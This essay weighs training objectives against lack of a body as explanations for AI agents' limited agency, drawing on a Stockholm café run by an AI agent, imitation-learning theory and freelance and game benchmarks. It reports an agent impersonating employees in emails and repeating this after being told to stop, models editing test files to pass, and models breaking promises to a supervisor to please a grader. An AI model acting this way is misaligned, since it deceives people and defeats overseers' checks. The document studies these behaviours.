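# Whether AI falls short of human-like agency because of its training objectives or because it lacks a body

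## The two explanations and what would tell them apart

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running software or buying things, and using the results to choose the next step. As of late 2026, such agents do many tasks well. They still differ from people in open-ended situations, where nobody has laid out the steps and the goal may need to change along the way.

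Two explanations for why AI falls short of human-like agency have developed in largely separate fields. The social-needs claim is that people become competent by learning to get what they need in a social game, a continuing interaction in which what each party gets depends on how the others respond. On this account, AI systems fall short because they learn from other objectives. The body claim is that an agent needs a physical body to interact with the world, and most AI systems have none.

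### An agent in charge of a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents with real money, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge. Human baristas make the coffee, and the agent, which runs on Google's Gemini model, does nearly everything else. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that its brief instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details alone, and ask for new tools if necessary. It then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café, and on some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Mona, the AI running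 a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

A defender of the social-needs claim would first point out that the agent doesn't need money. It was instructed to make a profit, but it is no worse off after a day with six customers than after a day with sixty. A manager with rent to pay would have watched the napkins more closely, and would have minded the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes an episode that fits this reading even better. The agent signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name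 faster. When told to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. People who behave like that lose the trust of colleagues whose help they need, and most of them learned this as children.

The agent's mistakes about the physical world are evidence for the body explanation. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested using the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that the eggs would likely explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches. It also applied for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Standing in the kitchen would have revealed that it had no stove, but so would a photograph or an equipment list. This weakens the body explanation, because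 the agent lacked information about one room and a body is only one way of getting it.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. New cafés lose money under human managers too, and there is no matching human-run café to compare this one with. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that an agent had run a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic for about a year, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and an office vending machine has captive customers. On the other side, all fifteen online businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money under three of the newest models, but the trial lasted only 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), which is not long to build a business.

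### What agency is, and whether a model can have it

Agency, in the sense that both explanations need, is the capacity to pursue goals over time by acting, observing the results and adjusting. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, take it apart further. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities:

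1. representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
2. having or acquiring goals, and directing resources at them
3. attaching expected values to the available behaviours
4. selecting a behaviour and starting it
5. planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
6. learning from the mismatch between what one expected and what happened
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control

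Each comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile of levels rather than a single score. The levels are low for a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a spot on a reef to anchor, and for a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room.

The café agent is good at planning a permit application but bad at monitoring its stock. Chai and Railton see a marked difference between current AI and living things in the capacity to set their own goals. Human operators mostly set an AI agent's goals and leave it to work out sub-goals, whereas animals and people also form and revise their end goals. The café agent's brief allowed it to switch to canned tomatoes, but not to conclude that Stockholm has enough cafés and do something else with the money.

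In *Agents without Agency*, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick object to treating agency as something a model has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular situations, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They would instead ask under what conditions people start treating an AI system as an agent, a question they take from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues. They also see a motive for calling models ever more "agentic", since a company that persuades the public that its product acts by itself can shift the blame for what the product does.

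The café partly supports them. The agent could apply for outdoor seating because the police's online service did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identification. Where a service does require it, the same model with the same skills cannot apply on its own. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH, asked in AP's report who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. That is a question about standing, and no test of the model can settle it. But whether the system orders bread before the bakery's deadline does not depend on whether customers consider it an agent. The two explanations try to account for this capacity, which a system can have or lack whatever people call it.

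Timaite and Castelle's relational view is that agency consists in how others treat an entity. The social-needs claim, which is easy to confuse with it, is only that the capacity for agency develops through dealing with others.

### Objectives and bodies

A training objective is the quantity that a learning system is trained to increase or reduce. In next-token prediction, the system learns to assign high probability to the next piece of text in a document; training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the pieces of text xₜ. In imitation learning, the system learns to copy recorded behaviour without being scored on the outcome. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards that depend on the results of its own actions, and training raises the expected total reward. A training objective is different from a goal given in an instruction. The café agent was assigned the goal of making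 a profit, but Google had trained the underlying model before the café made any sales.

Embodiment means having a physical body with senses and movement. Chai and Railton put robots and self-driving cars at one end of a spectrum and digital agents, which act only through software, files and messages, at the other. An assistant in a pair of smart glasses, for example, falls in between because it sees the physical world but relies on the wearer to act. The café agent is a digital agent, but it can ask its employees to do physical work, which makes it a less clear example of a system without a body than it first appears.

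### Weaker and stronger versions

The mildest version of the training-objective explanation is that AI systems have learned to predict when they should have learned from reward. If that is right, needs and other people are irrelevant, and enough practice on tasks with measurable results would close the gap. AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, offers some support for this view. Chai and Railton report that its play improved as its developers removed human input. However, a game of chess ends in an unambiguous result, unlike a month of running a café.

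A more demanding version asks for needs. A need is an internal condition that the agent must keep within bounds and that makes some outcomes matter to it. An agent that has only ever had assigned tasks has no reason to do anything once they run out, whereas hunger keeps supplying goals that nobody assigned. (The essay *Does robust agency require a self* goes further and ties robust agency to the active maintenance of a self distinct from its surroundings.)

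In *Social agency*, an essay he drafted in 2023, Elias Schmied argues that human planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from one another, rather than a product of tasks or hunger. He starts from temporal credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which past action earned a reward. When someone orders a cake a week ahead, it is hard to see how their brain would connect eating the cake to placing the order. Schmied argues that individuals never solve this problem. They order ahead because people around them do it and approve of it, and over thousands of years cultures have kept the habits that happened to work. He guesses that an animal as clever as a human but with less built-in social reward would get very good at moving around and meeting its physical needs but would never develop general planning. That guess counts against the body explanation,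 and equally against the view that needs alone are enough to produce general planning.

Schmied supports all this with introspection and everyday examples, and calls the essay a braindump. One reader pointed out that a person locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at the game, perhaps because the feedback comes so quickly. Schmied agreed, and said that anything with slower feedback is intractable to learn that way. Another reader noticed that "social learning" covers both picking up habits from people and learning to win their approval. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, because a language model has absorbed habits from human writing on a scale no child could match but has had little experience of a continuing relationship in which its own conduct earns or loses the other party's goodwill.

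The claim that AI needs a body could mean that an agent needs one while it acts or while it learns. If an agent needs a body only while it acts, engineers can train a model on text and fit it to a robot afterwards. If it needs one while it learns, adding the robot after training is too late, because the understanding is supposed to come from years of moving and seeing what happens. An adult who becomes paralysed and continues to run a business counts against a need for movement while acting, but is not evidence about learning, because that person had already spent decades moving around.

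An agent can also have a simulated body, which exists only in software that imitates the physics of a room. There it can practise a task many times without damaging anything. Chai and Railton caution that simulations capture only some elements of the world and that transferring skills out of them remains a significant challenge. If those skills did transfer well, the body claim would lose its most distinctive part, the need for a physical body. Only the loop from movement to sensation and back would matter, and that loop can run in a data centre.

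The two explanations are nearly the same at this point, because learning from reward and learning with a body both involve learning from the results of one's own actions. A person could think current systems lack exactly that without taking a position on where it has to come from. The real disagreement is about agents that have had plenty of such feedback but have no body.

### What each claim predicts

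| Case | Social-needs claim expects | Body claim expects |
|---|---|---|
| Bodiless agent trained by reward | Clear gains in pursuing and revising goals; in the stronger versions, only if the rewards act as needs or come from other parties' responses | Gains inside software, with persistent errors where success depends on physical things |
| Robot trained by imitation | Skilled movement, little ability to choose or change goals | More human-like pursuit of goals than a comparable system without a body |
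| Child with little movement | Near-typical agency, provided caregivers respond to the child's signals | Delay or lasting difficulty, worse the less the child can move |
| Child with little social contact | Serious difficulty with planning and long-term goals, despite normal movement | Near-typical pursuit of goals in the physical world |

None of these cases cleanly separates the two explanations. A robot that copies recordings has a body while acting but did not learn from its own movements, so someone who thinks the body matters during learning can say that a bad result doesn't count against their view. A child who cannot walk or reach still sees, hears and gets hungry, so that row tests movement more than embodiment. Children who grow up with little social contact have often also lacked food, toys and room to move. The two claims could also both be partly true, in which case both children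 would struggle, and it would be more useful to find out how much and at what.

### Why ordinary childhood cannot settle it

A thirsty infant reaches for a cup that is too far away, and a parent notices and hands it over. A robotics researcher can count this as practice in linking movement to its results. A theorist of needs would say the infant is learning through thirst which outcomes matter, and a developmental psychologist may say the infant is learning to get things from people. Ordinary children go through thousands of such moments with body, needs and caregivers all present, so each explanation can account for all of the improvement in agency over the early years.

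The difficulty extends beyond childhood. Bakshi (2026) stresses in *What General Intelligence Requires* that humans are the only known case of general intelligence, so researchers have only one example from which to work out which human properties general intelligence requires and which are incidental. Bakshi keeps only the properties whose absence would shut a system out of some substantial class of domains. This leaves 23 constraints, and Bakshi rejects the idea that any one missing ingredient, including embodiment, accounts for the gap. Bakshi may well be right that there are several, but the case for each constraint rests on argument, and a single working machine that lacks one of these properties could show that it isn't necessary.

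The informative cases are therefore the unusual ones: children whose development lacks one of the usual elements, animals with bodies and needs but a different social life, and machines that engineers can build with one element and without another. Machines allow the most control, but they resemble children the least, since they differ in almost everything else. Even if studies of children showed that people acquire agency through caregivers or through crawling, they could not rule out that something else could acquire it another way.

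### Memory, later learning and data

Some rival explanations need neither a social life nor a body, and in the shops the obvious one is memory. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the café's ordering mistakes are likely due to a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When old orders drop out of it, the agent has no record of placing them. In San Francisco another agent, Luna, manages a store and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, somebody first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself. A person with severe amnesia could make the same mistake despite having a healthy body and a full set of needs. An easy test is to give the agent a dependable record of its orders and rules and see which errors remain. The mistaken napkin orders would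 probably stop. The agent might also stop borrowing names, if the instruction to stop had dropped out of the context window before the second email.

An agent can consult a ledger entry about last month's mistake without having learned from the mistake, because the parameters of most deployed models stay fixed once training ends. Chai and Railton think such static models are insufficient for new tasks in new environments, and point to recent methods that let a model adapt while it works. Schmied, who approaches the question from the social side, similarly tells a reader that AI probably also needs some form of continual learning.

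The training data may also be part of the problem. Few documents record six weeks of bread orders next to what actually sold, and hardly anyone writes down that a kitchen has no stove. Better records might then close the gap without changing the objective. One result mildly supports explanations of this general kind. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, without training any of them specifically to keep a shop, and the business did better. But the company also rewrote the instructions and added tools, and successive models can differ in their objectives as well as their data, so nobody can credit the improvement to any one of these changes.

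## What prediction teaches and what reward teaches

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own objective. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. Later stages usually include learning from human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Anyone who blames the training objective for what AI agents can't do has to say which objective they mean, because the three measure different things.

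### Three objectives and what they score

The pieces of text that a language model predicts, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Developers usually put a minus sign in front of the sum of log-probabilities and have training lower the result, the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a document reads "the kitchen has no stove". If the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with 4.61 at a probability of 0.01.

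The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, so it doesn't depend on whether the document is true or whether a cook could work from it. The model's guesses also don't change the text it sees during training. After a bad guess, it still gets the real text up to the next position and predicts from there. Copying actions works in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation learning, in which a system predicts an expert's next action.

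In learning from human ratings, people first compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores two points higher than B, for instance, the probability that a rater prefers A is 88%. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce answers that get high scores. The scores apply to whole answers that the language model wrote itself, but they leave out what happens once somebody acts on an answer. A rater can judge whether an application for outdoor seating looks complete but doesn't send it to the police, so a convincing sketch of the wrong street may score well.

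Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does without the rater. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of programming, and a program checks the result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected total reward as:

J(π) = E_π[Σₜ rₜ]

π is the policy, meaning the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and rₜ is the reward at step t. For a programming task, every reward except the last may be zero. The subscript on E matters most here. It means that the average runs over the situations that the policy itself brings about, whereas the cross-entropy loss averages over documents that other people wrote. A model that makes a mess on step three has to deal with the mess on step four, and its score depends on how well it does so.

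The reward depends only on what the check covers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to edit the test files.

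### Why copying goes wrong

Suppose a system learns to drive by copying recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. Sooner or later the system drifts towards the edge of the road. The careful driver was hardly ever there, so the recordings contain little about how to get back, and the system's next action is likely to be worse than its last.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound like this:

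cost of copier ≤ cost of expert + εT²

T is the number of steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the copier's error rate in situations the expert encounters. The square appears because the copier can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and one mistake can add loss at every step after it.

With an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and a task of 50 steps (T = 50), the bound allows at most 0.01 × 50² = 25 extra bad steps, or half of the total. The average is lower. The copier completes all 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, and if it never recovers from its first error, it averages about 11 bad steps per attempt. In an example from Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, where a second error can correct the first, the average is 9.4.

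If slips didn't spread, 50 steps at 1% would cost only half a step. Ross and colleagues get back to roughly that figure by correcting the learner on its own mistakes. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), goes through a cycle:

1. The learner acts, and its errors take it into situations that the expert would have avoided.
2. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
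3. The learner retrains on everything collected so far, and acts again.

The main term in the extra loss is then uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example, u = 1 gives 0.5 instead of 25. If a wrong action cannot be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. In the café, missing a bakery deadline means one day without sandwiches, but a licensing official who has stopped trusting the agent's emails may continue to distrust them.

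DAgger uses no reward. The expert only shows what they would have done, and the worst-case error no longer grows with the square of the task's length because the learner practises in situations its own actions lead to. So compounding error is a good reason to doubt pure copying, but a poor argument that an agent must have needs. It does help the case for caregivers a little, because a parent who corrects a toddler's own attempt at pouring juice does what DAgger's expert does, and no number of recordings of adults pouring juice could provide that correction.

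Later theory has narrowed the case against copying. Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss, which is used to train language models, the number of demonstrations a copier needs can grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the copier uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copiers did no worse on longer tasks.

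Human writers and managers hardly fit those assumptions. Foster and colleagues found that when experts' choices vary, the quadratic dependence on sequence length returns unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Rohatgi and Block showed that when no setting of the parameters fits the data exactly, the error of next-token prediction, relative to the best available model, grows with sequence length, and no objective of the same style can avoid this. An agent that learned to run a café from other cafés' records would probably have this problem, though nobody has measured how badly it would do.

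### When a model takes its own output as evidence

A second problem affects even a model that copies perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize opens that box every time. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly learns that an opened box contains the prize.

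Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half, picks at random, and opens, say, box 1. If it treats this choice the way it would treat the same line in a recording, it raises the probability that the prize is in box 1 to one, when it should stay at one half.

The expert's choice in the recordings carried information because the expert knew something that was missing from the model's input, but the model's own choice carries no such information. Ortega and colleagues write P(θ | a) for the probability of a hidden state θ after somebody else takes action a, and P(θ | do(a)) for its probability after the model itself takes that action. The second should equal P(θ), the probability before the model acted. They call it self-delusion when a model treats its own action as evidence about θ, as if the expert had chosen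 it.

Over many steps, self-delusion can stop a system from exploring. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds, the version that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while the version that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly on the best machine in all three. Three runs do little more than illustrate the problem, but the same reasoning applies to longer tasks. If a human manager's records show an order for 3,000 gloves, that is a sign that the café needs gloves, because the manager has presumably looked in the cupboard, but an agent that reads back its own order learns nothing about what the cupboard contains.

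Compounding error goes away if the copier can match the expert exactly, but self-delusion remains however large the model or the dataset, because the expert's choices in the recordings do carry information about the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues propose the same kind of remedy as DAgger, in which an expert gives the right action in situations the learner has reached. They regard learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem. They concede that self-delusion may be negligible wherever observations reveal the hidden facts, as a look inside the boxes would.

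Something similar happens in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

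The team then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Models went wrong at turn 100 more often when the record contained more errors, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. A good predictor might well behave like this, since a text with some mistakes is likely to contain more.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may shift a model from continuing the text towards getting the task right. But these versions also start their reasoning afresh at each turn and don't refer back to their earlier answers, which could explain the result instead. Removing the history helped the other models too. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the second concerns memory management,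 which an engineer can change while keeping the same training objective.

### Predicting people who have goals

Prediction may still teach a model something about agency, because people wrote most of the text, usually to get something done. To predict how a letter of complaint continues, it helps to work out what the writer wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that, in predicting the next word, a model sometimes forms approximate representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text it generates, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

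Andreas's simplest demonstration uses an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, including their contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict the text without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he set the starting state to the average for type A, the network produced type-A text 89% of the time.

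Andreas finds the same pattern in a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues that used real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

These results are evidence that a text predictor can represent goals even though it has only seen words. They come from small networks and models that are now several generations old, and the agents of 2026 pursue assigned goals far more capably than any system Andreas could cite. It is harder to say whose goals they are. Andreas points out that his encyclopedia network isn't itself an author of any type. It writes as an A in one sample and as a B in the next, and nothing in its training favours one over the other. It learned from prediction how people with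 goals write, but someone else has to choose which of them it imitates.

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further and denies that the training objective settles what the trained system does. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use that brain to take a vow of celibacy. The essay also argues that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, so people would be predictors as much as language models are. In reply, *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* accepts that training for one thing can produce an ability to do another, but rejects the comparison between brains and language models. Even if brains did nothing but predict, they would predict different things, including their own motor commands and the internal states that keep the body alive.

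### The hungry child

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses hunger as an example in an online discussion with someone who had proposed raising an AI the way people raise a child. A child says "I'm hungry" when hungry, but a system that has learned only by prediction says it when people typically would. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine putting a camera in the child's place and training such a system on what the camera records. When the mother begins "How are", the system finishes her sentence, because that is the most likely continuation. He argues that adding an internal hunger signal wouldn't help, because the system would learn to ignore a signal that doesn't help it predict what it sees and hears.

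The proposal's author answered that prediction could work differently in a loop. At each step the system would receive an observation, update a written summary of its state and take an action, but it would be trained only to predict the observations. The author expected such a system to drift towards actions that make its surroundings more predictable. In another version, several language models would send one another messages while each kept learning from text. A dishonest or unclear model would lose partners that had useful information.

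Byrnes objected with an example in which an A leads to a B and then ten random characters in 99.9% of the training strings, and to a long row of Cs in the other 0.1%. Choosing C would make everything afterwards easy to predict, but a next-token predictor will choose B because B usually follows A. The author agreed that ordinary prediction works that way, and described the expectation about the new loop as an empirical prediction that could be wrong. Byrnes also noted that the models in the second version, unlike children, would already have learned from internet text, so their human-like behaviour would come from copying people.

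Byrnes has the stronger argument about pure prediction, with one qualification. If food reliably arrived soon after the hunger signal rose, the system would learn to use the signal to predict what it was about to see. It would then predict food but have no reason to ask for it. Byrnes explains hunger by saying that eating when hungry is rewarding, so an animal will eat even if it has never seen another animal do so. This is an argument for rewards that depend on an internal state. It doesn't depend on other people, and a body matters only as one place where such a state could exist. Byrnes himself was happy to suppose that the child in question was quadriplegic, since such children grow up perfectly well.

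### Learning from experience, and what a grader teaches

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the general case for reward in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI has used up much of the best human data, and that copying people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. In their view, future agents should learn mostly from their own actions, over long stretches of time instead of short exchanges. Their rewards should come from measured results in the world, not from a rater's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

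The results on copying fit this well, since both DAgger and the cure for self-delusion require a learner that acts. But an agent that began with experience alone would struggle to run a café, because reward teaches nothing until some attempt succeeds, and random attempts at a Swedish permit application don't succeed. In practice, text prediction supplies the first competent attempts and reward training improves on them, with large gains on tasks that a computer can check. The essay's programme also depends on somebody choosing what to measure, and a system trained on that measurement may learn to raise its score without achieving the intended goal.

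Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate the two, the researchers made pairs of copies of a model and trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never showed a model acting on these facts, so there was no behaviour to copy. Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not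 to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by using it. The measure is a difference between two rates:

grader gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

The models were snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Early in the run, the two copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A second test, with pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

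The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. There, too, the grader influenced the model more as the run went on, while the model's handling of conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a late snapshot of the model answering 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones.

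Redwood's two test-editing models provide a check on the method. On one style choice, training that rewarded cheating raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in the model built on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one built on Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had become more reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the o3 result comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the snapshots had not had the safety training that released models get. Still, text prediction alone does not easily explain a widening gap between copies that differ only in what they have learned about the grader.

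The result partly supports the mildest version of the training-objective explanation, on which reward is what is missing. Reward training made behaviour depend on its consequences, and the late snapshots adjusted to new information about those consequences without any example to follow. But they were adjusting to a score, which differs from a need in a way that matters for agency. A model can satisfy a grader by making unfinished work look finished, while a hungry person who convinces everyone that they have eaten is still hungry. A grader is also an unusual partner for a social game because it typically scores one attempt and has no further dealings with the model, so the model faces no later consequences for breaking a promise to please it.

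## How far AI agents without bodies have come

An automated grader may accept work that only looks finished, but a paying client usually opens the files. Online freelance jobs are also a good test of the body claim, because both the assignment and the result are sent as files. If agents fell short only because they have no body to act with, they should do about as well as people on these jobs.

### Paid projects with human judges

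In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts their total value at $144,000, or about $600 each. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio work, data analysis and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

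In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its current emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photo and a table of measurements and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8% (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). By the middle of 2026, the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also gives the rates of its closest competitors.

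| Agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
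| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

A rate of 41.3% is about 99 of the 240 projects. With a sample of that size, chance could move the rate by about six points either way, far less than the 23-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The testers also got better at running the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave the three models it tested in mid-2026 a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. The computing budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center also added a critic, a separate agent that checks each piece of work against the brief and sends it back until the work passes or the money runs out. The Center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

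The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned it on four older agents so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. A bathroom redesign shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a misshapen 3D model without textures. To notice the problem, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right program, and operating such programs is what current agents do worst. A developer who used this judge as a source of reward would be training models to produce attractive pictures without doing the design work.

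The Center found that agents' success rates stay flat or rise slightly on projects that took the professionals longer. This bears directly on agency because it suggests that agents' main difficulty isn't pursuing a goal for a long time. If it were, they should fail more often on longer projects. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. But current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, so a long project for a person may be a short one for an agent, which weakens the result a little.

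Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The index doesn't test other parts of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients, working out what they want when the brief is vague, and turning down jobs that aren't worth the trouble.

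### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games with no stated rules or objective. It is the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The agent sees the screen, picks an action and sees what changes. From this it has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which add new objects or constraints to the same rules, so it helps to remember what worked earlier. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists exploration, planning, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games require.

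The score, which *VISTA* (2026) explains, measures how efficiently the agent learns compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 40 actions, an agent that finishes in 40 gets full credit, one that finishes in fewer gets up to 115%, and one that needs 200 gets only part of the credit. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. An agent that presses buttons until something works will therefore score badly even if it wins.

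When the foundation released the games in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of them but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its predecessor had already reached 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

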